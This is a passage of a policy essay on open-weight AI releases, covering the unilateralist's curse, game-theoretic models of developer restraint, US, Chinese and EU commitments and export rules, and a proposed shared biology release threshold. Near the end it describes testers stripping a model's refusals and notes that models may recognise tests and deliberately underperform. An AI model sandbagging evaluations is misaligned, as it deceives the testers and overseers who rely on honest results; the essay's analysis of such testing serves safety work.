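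### Only a few developers can cross a given line

Protection against very dangerous open-weight models depends on the least restrained developer among those able to produce one. This differs from an island that needs a dyke from every family, because most organisations that publish weights couldn't produce a very dangerous model if they tried. For example, a university that publishes every model it makes does not weaken protection against browser attacks if none of its models can attack a browser.

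The group of developers able to release a given capability can be small. In the government tests of July 2026, the best American models could often run their own code in a browser, and Kimi K3 never could. As far as those tests show, only a few American companies could have given everyone that ability in July, and they kept their best models closed. They count as links too, because a closed developer can decide to release weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and thieves can steal weights.

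The number of developers who can release a dangerous ability also grows over time. The first to reach it decides alone whether the public gets it. A few months later three developers may have it, and eventually a dozen. The least careful developer doesn't matter yet if it is a year behind. The weakest-link picture is therefore a poor guide to abilities that have just appeared, though it works well for those that many developers already have.

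### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also go wrong when every member is careful and wants the best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

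The unilateralist's curse arises when any one member of a group can act for all of it and everyone's judgement is imperfect. The most optimistic member then decides, and that member is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

Suppose five developers each have a model they should not release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one developer resolves never to release, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The difference of nearly 7 points is the chance that this developer would have been the only one to make the mistake. But if one of its rivals is certain to release, the chance is 100 percent whatever this developer does.

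One developer's abstention reduces the risk less as the number of capable developers grows. With two developers, it cuts the chance of a release from 19 to 10 percent, but with twelve, only from 72 to 69 percent. Each of the five developers would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 2 percent to bring the group's risk back down to 10 percent.

These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent. If they aren't, the result can change a lot, even though each developer still has a 10 percent chance of releasing:

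| How the five decisions are related | Chance that someone releases | Chance if one abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 34% |
| Half of each developer's risk is a mistake that all five would make together | 28% | 23% |
| All five would make the same mistakes | 10% | 10% |
| No more than one would ever release | 50% | 40% |

Developers could plausibly make the same mistakes because they use many of the same public tests. If a test misses a danger, it may miss it in all five developers' models. In that case, withholding one model achieves less, but sharing evidence may achieve more, because a developer that finds the fault in the test and tells the others could prevent all five releases.

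Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should give weight to the rest of the group's views, for example by pooling information or following the majority. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, and a developer's tests wrongly clear 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 percent of safe ones. If the tests clear its model, the developer can be 89 percent confident that the model is safe. If it then learns that a rival's equally accurate, independent tests flagged an equivalent model, its confidence should fall to 64 percent, and a second such warning should reduce it to 28 percent.

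This works only if the developer knows why its rivals withheld their models. Alibaba probably kept Qwen4-Max closed mainly for commercial reasons, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a similar model would be dangerous to release. A company that withholds a model and publishes the model's test results gives its rivals much better evidence.

Deferring to a majority of leading developers would bias decisions towards caution, because companies that sell access to closed models profit when others don't publish. The unilateralist's curse can also lead to too few releases. If every developer could veto any release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the public would lose many useful models.

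### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

The curse can arise among developers who all want the same thing. If their interests conflict, it matters what each of them would prefer to do when the others hold back. Suppose Meta and Alibaba have equally dangerous models and each must decide whether to publish. This table ranks the outcomes for Meta under two sets of preferences, with 4 as the best:

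| Meta | Alibaba | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Withholds | 3 | 4 |
| Publishes | Withholds | 4 | 3 |
| Publishes | Publishes | 2 | 2 |
| Withholds | Publishes | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, Meta does better by publishing its model whether or not Alibaba does. If Alibaba has the same preferences, both publish and end up worse off than if they had both held back. In an assurance game, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Both could then hold back, but they could also both publish because neither trusts the other to show restraint.

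If the payoff ranks are treated as amounts, Meta should hold back in the assurance game when it thinks Alibaba is at least 50 percent likely to hold back too. Trust becomes harder with more developers. If Meta needs four rivals to hold back and they decide independently, it must be about 84 percent confident in each to be 50 percent confident in all four.

The same race can become either game, depending on how much risk each company bears itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race between two companies that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a company can develop safely and advance by 1 step, or unsafely and advance by 1.5. Unsafe development always earns more in each round, but at the end an unsafe company may lose everything it has earned.

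*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the equilibria of such a race when each company is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies earn 59 points each on average. An unsafe company racing a safe one earns 121.6 if it escapes the penalty, and two unsafe companies earn 68 each if they escape it.

If an always-unsafe company has less than a 51.5 percent chance of losing everything, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. Between about 13 and 51.5 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both were safe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, there are two equilibria, one where both are safe and one where both are unsafe, as in an assurance game. Above 92.1 percent, both companies are safe.

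In this race, the company that takes the risk also suffers the loss, but when a gang uses published weights to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital. This difference makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely for open-weight developers, unless courts, governments or public anger make them bear some of the loss. Pressure from Beijing may have had this effect on Moonshot and Tencent in late 2026.

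The best evidence of which game developers are in would be how they behave when they know their rivals are holding back. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would publish then, because it gains most when it is the only one to publish. A company in an assurance game would keep holding back and want proof that its rivals were doing the same. It should also be willing to let outsiders check its conduct, since its rivals need the same proof.

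The evidence so far is ambiguous. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company in an assurance game might write such a clause, but so might one that wanted an excuse to publish. The restrictions that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced within a month of one another look like a move towards shared restraint, but government pressure or commercial interest could also explain them.

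Developers may also have different incentives. A large company with other sources of income might prefer restraint if everyone else joined in, while a startup that needs attention to raise money might prefer to be the only one publishing. If that startup can build the dangerous model, the others' preference for restraint won't keep the model from the public.

Developers face the same choice with every new model. This repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that defects now may lose its rivals' cooperation later. The usual threat is to retaliate in kind, but with open weights that would mean publishing another dangerous model, which would harm the public as well as the company that defected.

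### What formal models of openness conclude

Landolt and colleagues, whose modelling supports giving defenders early access, also calculate what happens if everyone gets each new AI model at the same time. In that case, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while the defender's losses barely change.

Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations for each of the four steps between successive models. But the simulated developer counts the defender's losses as its own and has no rivals. The simulations are therefore more useful for advising a conscientious developer than for predicting what competing companies will do.

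In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model competition between developers. Each team wants to be as far ahead of its strongest rival, or as little behind, as possible. Opening a model brings a team outside contributions and a better reputation, but also lets its rivals learn from the model. A team therefore opens its model if it gains more than its strongest rival does.

Suppose three companies have scores of 100, 95 and 80, and each would gain 3 points by opening its model. If the leader opens its model, the second company gains 6 points by learning from it, and the leader's advantage shrinks from 5 points to 2, so the leader stays closed. If the company at 80 opens its model, the leader gains only 1 point by learning from it, and its advantage over that company shrinks from 20 points to 18. Companies that are behind therefore have the most reason to open their models.

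In this model, when there are only two companies, each company's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. That supports the futility argument's premise that rivals' releases are independent. With more companies, one company's choice can affect another's only by changing which rival is strongest.

Mladenovic and colleagues leave misuse out of the companies' payoffs and measure the benefit to society as total scientific progress. Their model can therefore predict which companies will publish, but not whether a release is harmful. A penalty for misuse would be simple to add. If legal liability reduced the payoff of the company at 80 by 2.5 points, the company would lose more than the 2 it gained by publishing and would keep its model closed.

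*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis, compares a company's model with other open models and predicts that a larger lead over them makes staying closed more attractive. In November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, which on Mladenovic and colleagues' account was a reason to publish. It was also well ahead of the next open models, which according to *Open Sourcing GPTs* was a reason not to. Moonshot published it. One case can't show which pressure is usually stronger, but it would be useful to know, because a company in this position is the one whose restraint would matter most for open weights.

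In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI companies that compete for commercial leadership and risk losing control of their own systems during a period of rapid progress. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. When they race, each uses half, and Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the chance to 6 percent.

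If only one company follows the rule, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

One company's restraint still achieves much more here than the futility argument suggests, mainly because Gan averages the three companies' hazards to get the total. The total therefore follows the sum rule and not the weakest-link rule, under which one company's restraint would achieve nothing unless its rivals responded. Even if the rivals didn't slow down at all, Gan's formula would put the chance of catastrophe at about 61 percent. The inputs are illustrative, and how rivals respond depends on the size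 of the prize. If the prize is small enough compared with what every surviving company keeps, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

Gan also finds that complete openness would end the race. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. They would slow to the pace that the common rule would set.

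A forum post, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, makes a simpler argument in the same direction. Suppose a company can charge users for the difference in value between its model and the best free one. Its current model is worth $5 a day to a user, the free one is worth $3, and a stronger model it could train would be worth $10. Over 300 days, training the stronger model would bring in an extra $1,500 per user. If a free model worth $6 appears after 100 days, the extra income falls to $1,300, so the company has less reason to train the stronger model. But without the stronger model, the company would earn nothing after day 100, so it might train it just to survive.

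Publishing weights is much less open than the sharing Gan describes. Weights come out after a delay and don't reveal how the company trained the model, so the company can still be ahead on the next one. Weights also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. Gan's model also leaves out criminals, who would benefit from openness without having to slow down, because the danger it considers comes from the companies' own systems.

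## Could American, Chinese and European developers agree on common release thresholds?

A rule binding every capable developer would do far more than one company's pledge, but nobody has negotiated one for open weights. Developers have signed several looser promises, and by the end of 2026 some had kept theirs.

### Three sets of promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) were among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed similar commitments under an industry alliance guided by the government.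 In July 2025 the European Union introduced a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act.

| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | Chinese commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | Not a party | Refused | February 2025 |
| Mistral | Signed | Not a party | Signed | None in full by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Signed | Signed | Not on the first list | None by June 2026 |
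| Alibaba | No | Signed | Not on the first list | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No | Signed | Not on the first list | December 2026 |

Outsiders could learn little about what a company would do from whether it had signed. Of the three Seoul signatories in the table, only Meta published a framework on time. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released Llama 4 two months later without publishing an assessment against that framework, and that Mistral had published only a way to screen user input. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul text, but its December 2026 policy says more about when to withhold weights than signatories were asked to say.

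The Chinese commitments closely resembled the Seoul ones, sometimes word for word, but left out the central idea of red lines that a company would not cross. Singer thinks the government may have seen such limits as too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy. The Chinese commitments also added a promise to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects. Earlier pledges by the same alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so its voluntary commitments can shape later regulation.

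### Similar lists of dangers

By 2026 Chinese researchers were writing red lines too. That July the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published the second version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers cyberattack, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The European code has nearly the same list, but groups biological and chemical weapons with nuclear and radiological ones. OpenAI is the outlier on manipulation, which it dropped in 2025 from the risks it tracks.

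A red line in the Shanghai framework is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to it. Most Western frameworks start instead from what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers cannot test a model for an outcome like an epidemic before releasing it, so a common threshold would have to resemble the yellow lines, which are also the part closest to Western practice.

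In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion to the Shanghai framework for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that no one had yet set out risk thresholds specific to these models. They keep the Shanghai framework's lines but recommend that an open-weight model count as crossing them at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't monitor users or cut them off. This is close to Meta's promise to test safeguards against people who can train a model further. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, which had published no framework by June. But the document is a guide for developers in general, and Z.ai does not promise in it to withhold any particular kind of model.

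### Beijing's draft export rules

A threshold has more force if a state backs it. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies whose export the state bans or licenses, and 23 of them concern AI. Ding and Anderson reported that the draft would ban exporting tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it would also ban exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities.

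Another part of the draft concerns leading models in general. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached that level, and the largest used about a fifth of it.
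- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, among them Kimi K3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

These conditions measure size and success much better than danger. Read literally, they could require a licence for a model because it is one of the ten safest in the world, while a small model with extensive knowledge of virology might need none. ChinaTalk describes the rules on leading models as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the ministry gave safety reasons, including misuse by non-state groups and the need to keep AI under human control. It also reports that the size rule applies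 to models trained on "important data", a broad legal category, which would make the rule somewhat narrower.

The draft would probably not stop many open releases. It exempts technology that is already public and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 19 days after the draft appeared, though the company may have planned that date long before.

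One measure took effect immediately, requiring Chinese companies to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance until the final list comes out. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. If so, Beijing will know before anyone else which powerful weights are about to become public.

Chinese technical standards are a slower route but may fit open weights better. TC260, the committee that writes many of the country's AI standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules for disclosing risks, prohibiting certain uses and dividing security duties. The previous version recommended excluding sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical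 weapons from training. This guidance is general and non-binding, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. After the first version, the committee took four months to draft a list of the standards it would need.

Xi Jinping has not decided how open Chinese models should be. In a July 2026 speech he encouraged "open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan, which predates the debate over model weights, and notes that Xi also called for security and control in the speech. He thinks a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, that a model could help create a new pathogen might persuade China's leaders to act. They might then require developers to filter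 their training data while still allowing open releases.

### Washington's review and the dialogue with Beijing

The United States has a testing programme for advanced models. The Trump administration has said little about it, but the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy, writing in August 2026, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies against a ban on Chinese models, and he thinks they won too much. On his account, Meta's and Moonshot's open models would reach the market with no independent review.

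MacCarthy would require every model, foreign or American, to pass a safety review before companies could offer it in the United States. China would then have a reason to negotiate over the tests, because its developers want American customers. He thinks the two countries can cooperate where their common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", as they already do against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He doesn't say what Washington would offer in return, beyond market access that Chinese developers already have.

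In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

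When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, Bessent told CNBC. This agreement is the closest the US-China dialogue has come to release thresholds, but no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

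Bessent's other remarks that week show how far apart the two sides are. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A government that sees Chinese models as the threat will find it hard to trust Chinese test results. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

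Some of the pressure for binding rules in the United States comes from the companies themselves. On 30 November Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for a federal law. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and a regulator could ban the release of models that were too dangerous. Amodei argues that only a law can make most companies comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models the same day.

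Such a law would bind Meta, Amazon and OpenAI at once, which no pledge can do. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but Trump could veto such a bill until January 2029.

The EU's AI Act already applies to open-weight models with systemic risk, even if the developer refuses to sign the voluntary code, as Meta did. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. China's draft, California's safety law and Meta's own framework all use 10^26, which looks like a common standard. China's ministry said it had consulted international practice. No Chinese model that existed in October reached that threshold, but the European one would cover the largest of them.

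### Two proposals for release in tiers

Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Safety institutes and outside experts would define the tiers, and governments would enforce them. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because nobody can reverse a release. It is also very demanding at the upper end, because people can strip out almost any safeguard added after training. A developer could rarely show that it had mitigated a dangerous ability unless it had never taught the model that ability.

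Tse and colleagues go further into the details. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring, because even modified versions pose acceptable risk |
| Yellow | Restricts or stages access, for example to vetted researchers or through an online service, while it evaluates whether to publish |
| Red | Suspends or postpones the release |

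A developer puts a model in a zone only after testers with full access to the weights have trained it further, edited it and combined it with other models to find out the worst a skilled attacker could get from it. The developer repeats the affected tests whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes materially. This is much closer to a usable common procedure than the Seoul commitments, which left each company to design its own.

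The boundaries between the zones are less clear. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things together, rather than test each separately: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can cope. A model crosses the threshold when the first three could cause more harm than society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a country with good DNA screening and unacceptable in one without. But published weights reach both countries on the same day, so a developer in Beijing or California would have to judge by the country with the weakest defences. Two careful developers could easily disagree about how weak those defences are.

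The paper's section on marginal risk is also in tension with its advice to set lower limits for open weights. It says that models well below the best closed ones need only light checks, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index in October, so it might qualify for light checks. But it was also far ahead of every other open model at the time, which made it the release that most needed checking.

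### A single threshold for biology

An agreement on five risk areas at once seems unachievable. A smaller agreement could cover a single model capability, leave companies free to decide everything else, and show whether the parties keep their promises.

Biology would be a better first subject for common thresholds than hacking, even though Beijing's draft already singles out hacking and British and American institutes have published comparable results for Chinese models. Coding skill is a large part of what developers sell, defenders want the same hacking abilities as attackers, and the American and Chinese governments probably want hacking tools of their own. Few customers need help growing a pathogen, and leaving a whole field out of the training data seems to work better than leaving out part of one. Attackers could also move much faster than defenders in biology, as Amodei argues. China's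 standards committee has already recommended excluding data about biological weapons.

The developers could make a short promise not to publish weights that, after an attacker had removed the safeguards, would let people without laboratory training carry out the main steps towards making a dangerous virus. This limit would be absolute, so a rival's release wouldn't raise it.

The test would have four stages:

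1. The developer gives the testers the exact files it intends to publish. They calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files.
2. The testers remove the model's refusals and train it further on biology within a fixed budget. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with as many resources as a developer. The budget should be at least a professional team's, because one such team can strip a model and post the result for ordinary users to download.
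3. The model gets web access. Filtering limits what a model knows, but the model can still make use of dangerous material that it finds online.
4. It answers perhaps 300 unpublished questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, which is the kind of help a novice is most likely to need.

If the parties set the threshold at 50 percent on a 300-question test, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a model whose true score is 50 percent would score below 47 percent about one time in six. To keep the chance of approving such a model under 5 percent, testers would have to reject any model that scored above about 45 percent. The parties would need to agree on that margin as well as the threshold.

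They would also need evidence that a score of 50 percent on the written test reflects how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. The best evidence would be a trial comparing novices who use the stripped model with novices who use only the internet. If 10 percent of novices can complete the laboratory steps without the model, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that doubles that rate. Nobody could run such a trial for every release, but one every year or two could check the written test, which the testers would use for individual models.

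The hardest question is whether developers can still set a threshold that no public model has crossed. In 2025, gpt-oss, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Kimi K2 already came close to human experts on tests of laboratory know-how. If those tests are a good guide to danger, developers would be promising not to release capabilities that are already public. It is more likely that the tests overstate what the models can do for a novice, and that a harder test would separate them from truly dangerous ones, but developers can't know this until they have built that test.

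### Who would run the test?

A developer that ran the test itself could train the model too little or choose easy questions, but Moonshot would find it hard to give unreleased weights to an American government institute, and Meta would find it hard to give them to a Chinese one. China's draft rules add a legal obstacle, because sending the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 to London for testing would probably count as an export.

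It is more realistic for each country to test its own developers' models. Concordia AI has assessed a DeepSeek model at the company's request, and CAISI tests American models. Each side could write half of the questions, and both could run them under the same written procedure. The questions would have to stay secret because developers could train on them, and because a detailed list of what goes wrong when people grow viruses is itself hazardous. A third country could hold them, and Singapore, which hosts an international exchange of AI safety scientists, is an obvious candidate.

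Suppose an American tester, a Chinese tester and one from a third country each had the error rates used earlier, wrongly clearing 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagging 20 percent of safe ones. If any one of them could block a release, they would block about half of safe models. If two had to agree to block it, they would clear about 3 percent of dangerous models and block about 10 percent of safe ones. This again assumes that they make independent mistakes, which they wouldn't if they all relied on the same questions. They could also all miss a model's abilities if it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models can increasingly do this.

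### How would anyone notice a breach?

Published weights are much easier to inspect than missiles or closed models. Anyone could check within minutes that a developer had released the model it submitted, by comparing the hash with the one the testers recorded. Any party could also repeat the whole test on the public files, which would expose a rigged result within weeks.

But detection would come too late to prevent the harm, since nobody could recall the weights. The agreement would have to deter breaches by making developers expect to lose more than they gained. If a breach earned a developer $100 million and had an 80 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would need to be more than $125 million. Cloud companies could impose a penalty like that by refusing to host any of the developer's models. The largest open models need expensive servers, so a developer shut out of Amazon, Google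 and Microsoft's clouds would lose many of its paying customers. Chinese cloud companies would have to join in, or a Chinese developer would lose only foreign business.

Developers would gain little from breaking an agreement limited to biology. A defector would avoid the work of filtering, might publish a few weeks earlier, and would keep some medical research customers, for whom a model that knows less about viruses is less useful. It would not win the general market, because a filtered rival could be just as good at coding, translation and everything else most people pay for. A developer that broke a similar agreement on hacking would probably also have the best coding model.

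The parties would still need a rule for what happens after a breach. If the agreement collapsed at once, a single reckless release could free every developer from the thresholds. American export law offers a model, since a president who keeps a control despite foreign substitutes gets a limited time to negotiate with the suppliers. Developers could likewise keep to the thresholds for six months after an outside release, and anyone who wanted to publish sooner would have to show that the substitute matched their own model's capabilities in biology.

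### Newcomers

Amazon had the leading American open-weight model by December 2026, but an agreement signed by the leading developers a year earlier would not have included it. Because the leaders can change this quickly, an agreement has to cover companies that are not yet among them. National law does this best. An American statute of the kind Amodei wants, the European AI Act and the final version of China's export rules would each cover a new company as soon as it had a powerful enough model.

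The parties would need to decide which models to test, because nobody can strip and retrain the thousands uploaded each month. A cutoff of 10^26 operations would have exempted every Chinese developer in October. A lower cutoff would catch more models, but a company that distilled a stronger model might stay under it. A better rule would require the full test for any model that scored within a few points of the best open models on a cheap biology screening test. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could run the screening on large new uploads.

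Altered versions of old models raise the same problem. Under the European code, someone who changes a model takes on a developer's responsibility for it if the change significantly alters its abilities or its systemic risk. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Having testers tamper with a model before they apply the threshold partly avoids the question, because the original developer then has to leave room for what others might add.

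Some developers will be in countries that don't join any agreement. They would probably build on another developer's weights, as Rakuten and Singapore's Sea-Lion did. If the available models lacked knowledge of pathogens, these developers would have to add it themselves. They could still use older models that have this knowledge, so the agreement would offer less protection for as long as those models remained useful.

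### Distrust, competition law and money

The American and Chinese governments each have reason to suspect the other's motives. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on chips that Chinese companies use, and China's draft treats Chinese models as technology to protect from foreigners. In its July position on open weights, Anthropic asked Washington to limit chip sales to China and stop distillation. A Chinese developer could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic, which also calls for common safety tests, mainly wants Chinese companies to fall behind.

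An American slowdown might not need Chinese consent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have about six months less progress to copy. If this is right, the United States could regulate its own developers without losing its lead, which would delay but not prevent a Chinese company from being able to publish a dangerous model. The estimates depend on how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones, which outsiders can't measure well.

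Competition law is a more ordinary obstacle, because rivals who agree not to sell something look like a cartel, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that low bids would endanger the public. Open-weight developers would face less legal risk if they agreed only on how to run and publish a test, and each decided alone whether to release. A law that set the threshold would remove most of the difficulty, which is another reason to prefer it to a private pact. Officials would also have to watch for companies that sell closed models and want the threshold to be as low as possible.

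Developers and governments would probably still argue about the tests. DeepSeek and CAISI have already reached very different results for V4 Pro, but in that case DeepSeek wanted its model to look more capable. Under a threshold, both DeepSeek and Meta would want their models to look less capable, so each government might accuse the other's testers of leniency.

Commercial need matters most for startups. Moonshot and Z.ai depend on open releases to win users and investors, so they would resist a limit on general ability but would lose little from one concerning viruses. Z.ai has in effect already accepted a delay, since it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

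The American and Chinese developers list nearly the same dangers, and Bessent expects the two governments to compare ways of testing models before release. A treaty still looks unlikely while Trump rejects international regulation. The two countries could more easily adopt separate national rules, with their testers comparing methods through the dialogue. These rules would protect people almost as well as a treaty if their thresholds were roughly the same. Each government could check the other's enforcement by downloading and testing the released models. Neither government has yet said which capabilities would lead it to stop a company from publishing a model's weights.
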